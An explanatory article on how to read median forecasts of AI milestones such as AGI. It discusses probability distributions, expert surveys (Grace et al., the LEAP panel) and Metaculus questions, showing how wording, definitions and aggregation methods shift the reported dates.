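# How to judge forecasts of the form "50 percent by a given year" for AI milestones

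## What a "50 percent by a given year" forecast says

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which can be a level of capability or an effect on the world. A common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Other forecasters prefer a narrower milestone, such as the automation of remote office jobs, or a broader one, such as AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. People usually quote a timeline as the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

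*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts of AGI had shifted within five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. Officials, investors and heads of laboratories now plan around these forecasts, so it matters what such a date means and how much it leaves out.

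### The distribution behind the date

Let T be the time from today until the milestone arrives. A complete forecast gives, for every length of time t, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then:

F(t) = probability that T ≤ t

The cumulative probability F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. It starts at zero and never falls as t grows. "50 percent by 2036" fixes one point on this curve, the median, where F reaches 0.5. A forecaster who gives it thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by 2036. This does not imply that the forecaster expects it to arrive in or near 2036.

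Even the one point that such a forecast gives is slightly ambiguous, since "by 2036" could mean by the start of the year or by the end. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reconstructed its members' old medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), it had to assume that a year given without a month meant the middle of that year. A six-month difference matters quite a lot for a date two years away but hardly at all for one in the 2050s.

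A forecaster can give points on the curve as the date for a set probability or the probability for a set date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put published timelines into both forms in one table. One forecast gives 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Its 10 percent date is 2031, its median is 2052 and its 90 percent date is after 2100. Some forecasters had supplied only a few of these figures, so Epoch filled the gaps by fitting a curve to the known ones, which requires more than a median. Epoch warned that this step was partly subjective.

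The 80 percent interval runs from the 10 percent date to the 90 percent date. The mode is the most likely year of arrival, where the curve climbs fastest. For AI milestones the mode often comes well before the median, because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo published a distribution for the arrival of AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this distribution as "four years" because almost everyone would hear "between three and five".

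One more quantity comes from the study of how long machines last. Nineteenth-century insurance companies developed the theory to set their rates, and engineers now use it to predict when parts will fail. In NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given moment among the units that have survived until then. The handbook compares it to the reading on a car's speedometer. For a milestone, it measures the chance of arrival in the next short period, given that the milestone has not arrived yet:

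h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here f(t) is the slope of F at time t. The cumulative probability can only rise, but the hazard rate can go up or down.

Epoch AI applies this way of thinking to AGI in its simplest form, for a forecaster who knows almost nothing except that AGI has not arrived in the past N years. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a probability of 1/(N + 2) for the next year. After 70 years, counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, that is 1 in 72, and each further year without AGI lowers it slightly. Readers need not accept a forecast based on so little information, but it shows that a rule for the hazard rate is enough to generate a whole distribution, in this case one with a median 71 years away. A single summary figure is not enough. Maghsoodloo points out in lecture notes on reliability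 engineering that a part's hazard rate determines its average lifetime, but not the reverse.

### Why "a two-year timeline" is ambiguous

A forecaster's "two-year timeline" for an AI milestone usually cannot be the average of their distribution, as it could be for most waiting times, because the distribution usually has no finite average, or mean. A mean weights every possible arrival time by its probability. If the milestone might never arrive, for example because of a permanent ban or a catastrophe from some other cause, one possible arrival time is "never", which no number of years can represent. Treating "never" as an infinite wait makes the mean infinite, even if the probability of "never" is one in a thousand.

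The conditional mean avoids this by averaging only over the cases in which the milestone arrives, so it exists more often, though not always. Under Laplace's rule, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but the probability of very long waits shrinks so slowly that the average wait is still infinite. Even when a conditional mean exists, it can mislead badly. If one forecaster thinks AGI is 95 percent likely to arrive at some point and another thinks it is 30 percent likely, but both would expect it in five years if it came at all, their conditional means are identical. The median is more reliable because it counts "never" as later than every date. Only the first forecaster has a median, which is right because the second thinks AGI probably won't arrive.

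Müller and Bostrom ran into this problem in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked several groups of AI researchers and theorists by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of what the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or answer "never". Of 170 responses, 7 (4.1 percent) had "never" for the 50 percent year and 28 (16.5 percent) had it for the 90 percent year. Excluding the "never" answers, the median 50 percent year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. This mean averages over people, while a forecaster's own mean averages over possible futures, but very late dates can distort both. In the survey, a few very late answers pulled the mean four decades past the median, and no answer could be early enough to offset them.

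"Two years" could be a mode, a median, a conditional mean, or just a date the speaker considers plausible enough to worry about. When Ord was writing in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution would have supported "two years" as its mode and "four years" as its median, so he could have given either figure without changing his mind. Newspapers have confused such quantities. The AI Futures Project complained that several of them had compared its old modal year with the output of its new model when every input was set to its median value. That output can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with varying inputs. It also isn't necessarily what the forecasters believe, because their all-things-considered forecasts adjust the model's results for what they think the model leaves out.

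### Two forecasts with the same median

How much can a median leave open? Suppose that on 1 January 2027 two forecasters both give a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years, by the start of 2036. Suppose also that each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. This is a convenient shape for the purpose. It gives no probability to dates before today, it has a long tail to the right, and, as NIST sets it out, two numbers describe it completely: the median and a spread, σ. The cumulative probability after t years is

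F(t) = Φ( ln(t / 9) / σ )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can compute. At t = 9 the logarithm is zero and Φ(0) = 0.5, so the median is nine years whatever the spread. Let one forecaster have a spread of 0.5 and the other a spread of 1.5.

The chance of arrival within three years is Φ(ln(3/9) / spread), where ln(3/9) is −1.099. With the narrow spread, −1.099 / 0.5 = −2.197, and Φ(−2.197) is 0.014, or 1.4 percent. With the wide spread, −1.099 / 1.5 = −0.732, and Φ(−0.732) is 0.232, or about 23 percent.

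The bell curve has 10 percent of its area below −1.2816 and 10 percent above +1.2816, so inverting the formula gives an 80 percent interval from 9 × e^(−1.2816σ) to 9 × e^(1.2816σ) years. That is 4.7 to 17.1 years for the narrow spread and 1.3 to 61.5 years for the wide spread.

| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | start of 2036 | start of 2036 |
| 80 percent interval | 2031 to 2044 | 2028 to 2088 |
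| Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | 1.4% | 23% |
| Chance of arrival by the start of 2037 | 58% | 53% |
| Chance of no arrival by the start of 2057 | 0.8% | 21% |
| Most likely single year | 2034 | 2028 |
| Mean | 2037 | 2054 |

Both forecasters can say "50 percent by 2036", and they nearly agree on the chance that the milestone arrives within ten years. But their probabilities for the next three years differ by a factor of more than sixteen. Both consider arrival in 2036 itself unlikely, with a chance of about 8 percent in the narrow forecast and 3 percent in the wide one.

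Over these years, the narrow forecaster's hazard rate rises while the wide forecaster's falls. For 2027, the narrow forecaster gives the milestone a chance of about six in a million, and the wide forecaster gives it about 7 percent. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2036, their chances for that year are 17 percent and less than 6 percent, respectively. After those nine years without the milestone, the narrow forecaster expects it soon, while the wide forecaster expects a long wait. This is also why a median can move later merely because time has passed.

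The lognormal curve assumes that the event eventually happens, so F(t) approaches 1. That suits fuel pumps, which all fail in the end, better than AI milestones, which may never arrive. If both forecasters add a 20 percent chance that the milestone never arrives and scale down the rest of the curve to fit, their medians no longer coincide. The narrow forecast's median moves to the middle of 2037 and the wide forecast's to the middle of 2041. Neither forecast reaches 90 percent any more, so their 80 percent intervals have a start date but no end date.

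One person's forecast may have a wider spread than another's because they have different views of how research advances. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself and accelerates without limit. Under the paper's illustrative settings, the explosion is 16.65 months away if progress is perfectly smooth. If progress instead comes from separate ideas that arrive at random, the date has a distribution, which is narrow when there are many small ideas and wide, with a long right tail, when there are a few large ones. In the versions with fewer, larger ideas, the chance of an explosion within a year is 14 to 20 percent, although that figure depends on how the modeller matches these versions to the smooth one. The paper offers these numbers as illustrations of its theorems, not as forecasts. But they show why someone who thinks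 AI advances through rare breakthroughs might have a wider spread than someone who expects steady progress, even if both give the same median year.

### Four tests of adequacy

None of this makes a median a bad way to state a forecast. Whether it is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it, and four questions help to settle that:

- Is the definition of the milestone good enough for people to agree afterwards on whether and when it arrived?
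- Does the forecaster state the conditions under which the forecast holds?
- Does the number carry the part of the distribution that its user needs?
- Can anyone check it?

A resolution criterion is a definition precise enough to settle whether a milestone has been reached, and it is hard to write. Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what "most" meant, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions in which most people work. The problem gets worse as the milestone gets closer. In Forethought's essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for it, but once they are in the mist they may disagree about whether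 they have entered it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but grants that the point is debatable. Better definitions would not end the argument about dates, though. Sarma and colleagues conclude that much apparent disagreement about AGI comes from differing definitions, but that substantial disagreement remains among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

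A forecast's conditions are easily lost when people repeat it. Müller and Bostrom told their survey respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so the survey's 2040 forecast is conditional on that assumption. A respondent who answered 2040 might also have thought such a disruption 20 percent likely and expected no high-level machine intelligence by 2040 if it happened. That person's overall probability for 2040 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so quoting the answer without the condition would overstate what they believed. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies.

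The part of the distribution a user needs depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project can use "50 percent by 2036" from either forecaster in the example if they care only whether the milestone is more likely than not to arrive before the project ends. An official deciding whether to have emergency plans ready by 2030 needs the probability for that year, because the two forecasters' figures, 1.4 percent and 23 percent, may call for different budgets. A pension fund might care most about the 21 percent chance that the milestone has not arrived by 2057. Planning for several of these possibilities at once requires something closer to the full distribution. Even then, two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably act differently if they have different aims or tolerance for risk.

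A lone median is least useful for checking a forecast against what happens. A forecaster who gave 50 percent by 2036 was not wrong if the milestone arrives in 2029, or if it has still not arrived by 2045. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can be checked, but this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Stating more of the distribution would also help. Arrival before 2030 would favour the wide forecast over the narrow one by more than sixteen to one, but only if both forecasters had recorded their three-year probabilities in advance, because their medians are the same.

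## Two surveys of experts: how the question changes the median

A forecaster who says "50 percent by 2036" chose that year, but the median from a survey may match nobody's answer, because researchers calculate it from many people's replies to several questions. How the researchers word the questions and do the arithmetic can move the median by decades.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

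The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks researchers when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 wave, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent of those with a working address. The team offered each person $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have little reason to join or stay away.

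The people who reply to a survey can still differ from those who don't. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected the main milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else, and people with that background were only 84 percent as likely as average to reply. In *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, Grace infers that an unbiased sample would have given earlier dates. But the wording of the questions made a much bigger difference.

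Grace and colleagues wrote every question about dates in two formats and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having arrived. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the milestone would have arrived by each. A respondent with a settled probability distribution would give points on the same curve in either format.

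The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The survey asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined answers of respondents who supplied years put the 50 percent point 17 years after the survey, in 2040. For those who supplied probabilities, it was 34 years after, in 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

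This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by a change in presentation that ought not to matter. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two halves held different views. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. That is reasonable, but a survey of the same population that used only one format would have published a date seven years earlier or ten years later, depending on the format.

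Comparisons between survey waves are more reliable. The combined 50 percent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The questions hardly changed, so any constant bias from their formats should largely cancel out. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample expected the milestone within 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave a date within about three months of the one given by the newcomers. Researchers' expectations therefore probably moved earlier by a decade or more between 2022 and 2023, even though the survey doesn't show which year they really had in mind.

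### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points per milestone. To get a full distribution, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three. Its curves are lopsided in much the same way as the lognormal. Two numbers determine each curve, and the team chose the pair that made the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's stated probabilities as small as possible. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents at each date:

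F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published median is the year in which this average reaches 0.5.

Averaging the years instead would have had the same problem as Müller and Bostrom's mean, but worse, because the team entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, gives a raw mean of about 457,000 years until there is a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. When the team averages probabilities, someone who answers "never" contributes a zero at every date of practical interest.

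Fitting the curves also introduces errors. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three, and Adamczewski found that the team's method sometimes fitted two of the answers well and the third poorly. For one respondent who had answered 90 percent within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that go through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed, so the fitting errors do not explain the difference of decades.

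### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The survey also asked a random subset of respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition again excluded the advantages of being human and told respondents to think of feasibility. The combined 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task.

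The order of the two dates is odd, because if an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. An earlier date for occupations could be defended, since some tasks belong to no job, but a date seven decades later is hard to justify. The gap was more than sixty years in all three published waves.

The raw answers already contain the gap, before anyone has fitted or averaged a curve. These are the median replies that Adamczewski lists for 2023:

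| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The horizons in the last row differ because of a mistake in an earlier wave, which the team kept so the waves would stay comparable. The gap appears in both formats, so the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities does not explain it.

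Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what explains the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. They suggest several possible causes, some of which can be roughly tested. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars, bans or collapses. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curve for occupations reached 20 percent only in 2051, by which time the curve for tasks had passed 50 percent. Suppose that respondents saw the two milestones as the same, and that a disruption would rule out arrival by 2051. If d is the chance of a disruption, then 0.5 × (1 − d) = 0.2, so d = 0.6. To explain the gap, respondents would need to have seen at least a 60 percent chance of such a disruption within 28 years. Some may have, but it is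 hard to believe that the group as a whole did.

Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. Thinking about particular hard cases may lead people to give later dates, and the survey offers slight evidence that it does. One of the 39 individual tasks was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The combined answer gave this a 50 percent chance of happening within 27 years (it has already happened). For all tasks together, which must include this one, the figure was 24 years. Respondents who considered the single difficult task therefore placed it later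 than other respondents placed the whole set. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because everyone who answered about all occupations had answered about specific ones first, and a proper test would have left out the specific questions for half of them.

After talking with people who tried out the questions, the team also suspects that the word "occupation" makes respondents think of physical work, or of workers actually being replaced, in a way that "task" does not. Both readings contradict the definitions, since "every task" includes physical tasks and both questions included an instruction to ignore adoption. The readings are still plausible because respondents work through such surveys quickly, with the median respondent taking an estimated 16 minutes to finish this one.

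A third estimate of the same date is closer to the answer about tasks. The team asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years. However, the projection ignored acceleration and applied to one area at a time, so it only weakly supports 2047.

None of these explanations accounts for the 69-year gap by itself, but a mixture of them probably does. Whatever the cause, the gap is so large that neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much trust as a statement of when researchers expect machines to overtake people. In practice, the earlier date is quoted more often. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted at least one of the dates. Six gave only 2047, the date for tasks, and one gave both.

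### Averaging the experts or finding the middle one

Adamczewski's reanalysis pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight. To combine the respondents' curves, it takes the median probability at each date, where the original analysis took the mean. The result is a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

| | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
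|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50 percent date for occupations is 2110 here and 2116 in the published paper because Adamczewski reran the analysis with new code.)

A small example shows why the choice between mean and median matters. Suppose five experts give a milestone chances of 1, 2, 5, 40 and 90 percent by 2040. The mean is about 28 percent and the median is 5 percent. If the same experts give chances of 10, 60, 95, 99 and 100 percent by 2100, the mean is about 73 percent and the median is 95 percent. The mean curve starts above the median curve and finishes below it, because a few experts with high estimates raise the mean early and a few doubters lower it later. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone examined.

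The survey's real answers show the same pattern. The mean curve for occupations reaches 10 percent in 2037, only 14 years after the survey, although respondents asked when the chance would reach 10 percent gave a median of 40 years. A minority with short timelines produced that early date. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities for occupations form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. Few respondents think the chance is about even at such a date, so an average of around 50 percent mostly reflects how many people are in each cluster.

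The median curve climbs quickly through this period, as the middle respondent changes from someone who gives the milestone a low probability to someone who gives it a high one. This helps explain why the last row of the table spans only 55 years from the 20 percent date to the 80 percent date, compared with 79 years for tasks alone under the original method. The last row also includes a second question with much later answers, and averaging those in would have widened the range. The range is narrower because the median discards much of the disagreement among experts.

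Which method is better depends on the purpose. A planner who regards every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean, since it gives the chance of arrival according to a respondent picked at random. The median describes a typical respondent. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. For forecasts of 0.1 and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is about 5 percent, while this method gives about 1 percent. That method fails here because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer can force the result to 0 or 100 percent.

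Adamczewski expresses "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chooses it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years. Adamczewski is moderately confident in pooling the two questions. The case for pooling is that they are two framings of one question, and that the original team already pools its two answer formats. Reporting separate results would also let readers pick the one that suits them. But if respondents understood the questions as being about different things, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of any particular event.

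The best-supported recommendation is to show how much the experts differ. For automation by 2048, a quarter of the respondents gave a chance below 1 percent and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. Respondents may not realise how much they differ. When Grace and colleagues asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44 percent answered "not much". Adamczewski also advises against quoting the 50 percent year alone, and suggests giving two points on the curve, such as the dates for 20 and 80 percent. This preserves some of the uncertainty, but both dates still depend on the choice of method.

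### An expert panel's conditional forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and evaluate forecasts, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. LEAP surveys a chosen group every month, while Grace's survey asks thousands of authors to complete one survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute's announcement lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts.

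For most quantities, LEAP asks each panelist for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues use these to separate the uncertainty within each expert's forecast from the disagreement between experts. Across the first three surveys, uncertainty within forecasts made up 49 percent of the total variation, and disagreement between experts made up 51 percent. A summary of the typical expert's own uncertainty therefore leaves out about half of the variation in the panel's views.

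In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The definition is more detailed than those in Grace's survey. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

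Experts and superforecasters estimated how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts' forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80 percent, and their conditional median was 2047.

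The heading above these figures refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to mistake for an even chance by 2050. The date applies only to the futures in which the event happens before 2100. To get the overall probability, one multiplies by the chance of being in one of those futures:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
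| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. If the conditional probability rises evenly from 50 percent in 2050 to 75 percent in 2065, the median falls near 2057. It could be slightly earlier, because the curve is probably steeper at the start of that period than at the end. The overall 80 percent interval has no end date before 2100.

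These figures are only approximate, because the 80 percent and the dates are medians of separate answers, and the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Suppose one member of a three-person panel gives the event a 95 percent chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a 90 percent chance by 2050. The second gives 80 and 20 percent, and the third gives 40 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the members' overall chances for 2050 are about 86, 16 and 20 percent, with a median of 20 percent. The error for the real panel may be smaller, and it could go in either direction. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median avoids the error, but requires the individual responses.

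Even the corrected date is hard to compare with the earlier survey's 2047. LEAP's milestone is easier in that it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job and permits a higher cost than a human worker's. The panel also answered two and a half years later and named years for given probabilities, the format that produced earlier dates in Grace's survey. These differences should all make LEAP's date earlier, yet it is about ten years later. LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that most panelists agree should make the date later, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The mix of professions does not obviously explain it either, because Murphy and colleagues found few reliable differences between computer scientists, economists and the other groups. Finding the cause would require asking the same people both questions.

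### Letting a panel decide whether AGI exists

The event LEAP asks about is a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as AGI existing. The advantage is a resolution criterion that anyone can check by counting the panel's votes, whereas people may well disagree about whether a system outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation.

The price is that the forecast now includes a judgement about the panel. The probability that a majority agrees is

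P(AGI) × P(majority agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees, given no AGI)

It equals the probability of AGI only if the panel makes no errors or its two kinds of error happen to balance. The date can shift as well. Panelists may agree years after the achievement because they need time to satisfy themselves about every occupation, or an impressive system that falls short of the definition could persuade them too early. The institute announced in 2025 that LEAP would run for three years, so settling a forecast about 2050 would require someone to keep the panel going or assemble a successor, whose members might have different standards.

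A similar question had already caused trouble in the panel's first survey. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

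In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70 or 90 percent, not 55. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30 percent of colleagues to choose "slow" would answer 30 percent whether they were barely confident in that prediction or almost certain of it.

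In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal calculates how far apart the readings can be. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance could give a 36 percent chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid". This would happen if they thought the panel would recognise rapid progress 90 percent of the time and wrongly report it 20 percent of the time when progress was slower (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The predicted share of votes also depends on the scoring rule, even when the person's beliefs stay the same. In a similar example, the best answer was about 35 percent under LEAP's rule, which penalises the square of the error, but would have been 20 percent under a rule that penalises its absolute size.

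The institute accepted the point about wording, and by 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that it can score the panel's accuracy only on questions with checkable answers, and that the group's eventual judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. It also argued that the correction had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several questions. titotal granted much of this but thought the result would remain doubtful, since nobody knows which question the respondents believed they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. titotal proposed asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a separate question about the panel that could be scored.

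Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, and might have drawn people's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. We can't measure any such effect because the survey didn't give a random half of the panel a second version of the question, as Grace's survey did.

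The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because it asks for the chance of one definite event, majority agreement, though that event still depends on the panel's judgement. An accurate summary is that the experts gave roughly a 40 percent chance that most of the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists.

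## The Metaculus forecasts of general AI: when a moving forecast is reasonable

Surveys record people's views at set times, but on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people can change a forecast whenever they like. Its two long-running questions about general AI therefore track how expectations have moved since 2020, and they have moved a long way. Forecasters may have learned a lot, or they may have kept overreacting to the news, and a graph of their medians cannot by itself show which.

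### What the two questions ask

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal. It must also score 90 percent on common-sense puzzles about pronouns, match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

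*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) opened that August and has stricter criteria. A Manifold prediction market with the same title and criteria quotes the main one, a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which both sides can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well in every subject of MMLU, a broad academic exam, and solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark. A demonstration, a credible statement from the developers or a vote by a small committee can settle the question.

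Because one system must meet all four conditions, the milestone arrives only when a system can meet the hardest one. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an AI system will be able to assemble the model car by 2030, the whole milestone can have at most a 40 percent chance by then, however good chatbots become. News about chatbots should therefore change this forecast only as much as it changes expectations about the hardest remaining condition.

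The Metaculus criteria may no longer match what people mean by AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls them too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too lax because they require neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas. A system could meet the criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Ånestrand, in *Forecasting AGI*, also doubts that meeting them would amount to AGI. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the bar is too low at 76 percent, but the market is tiny and its creator will settle it by personal judgement.

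The weakly general question is even further from ordinary usage. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the question's Turing test is its hardest condition, because it is the only one in which anyone tries to make the system fail. Yet The Decoder reported the question's median under the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Someone planning for the automation of office work or research can't take a date from either question, or even tell whether the published date is too early or too late for that purpose. Nobody knows how many forecasters have read the criteria closely, and those who haven't are forecasting their own idea of AGI.

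### From fifty years away to about four

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once n people have answered, it takes roughly √n new forecasts to change the result substantially, or about 44 for a question with 1,900 forecasters.

In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was about five years away. In Forethought's essay, Ord takes this fall as a sign that forecasters are responding to evidence. The median for weakly general AI fell just as steeply. According to The Decoder, it was about 2050 in early 2020, and it later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

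A straight line through the falling medians for general AI dropped 5.5 years for every year that passed, and would have met the present in October 2025. Instead, the forecast turned round:

| General AI forecast made in | 25 percent by | 50 percent by | 75 percent by | Years to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 5.1 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 7.6 |
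| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 6.7 |
| Between July and October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 4.2 |

The median date for weakly general AI moved similarly. In the winter of 2024–25 it was near the start of 2027, in June 2026 it was June 2028, and in the latest of these forecasts it was 3 September 2027.

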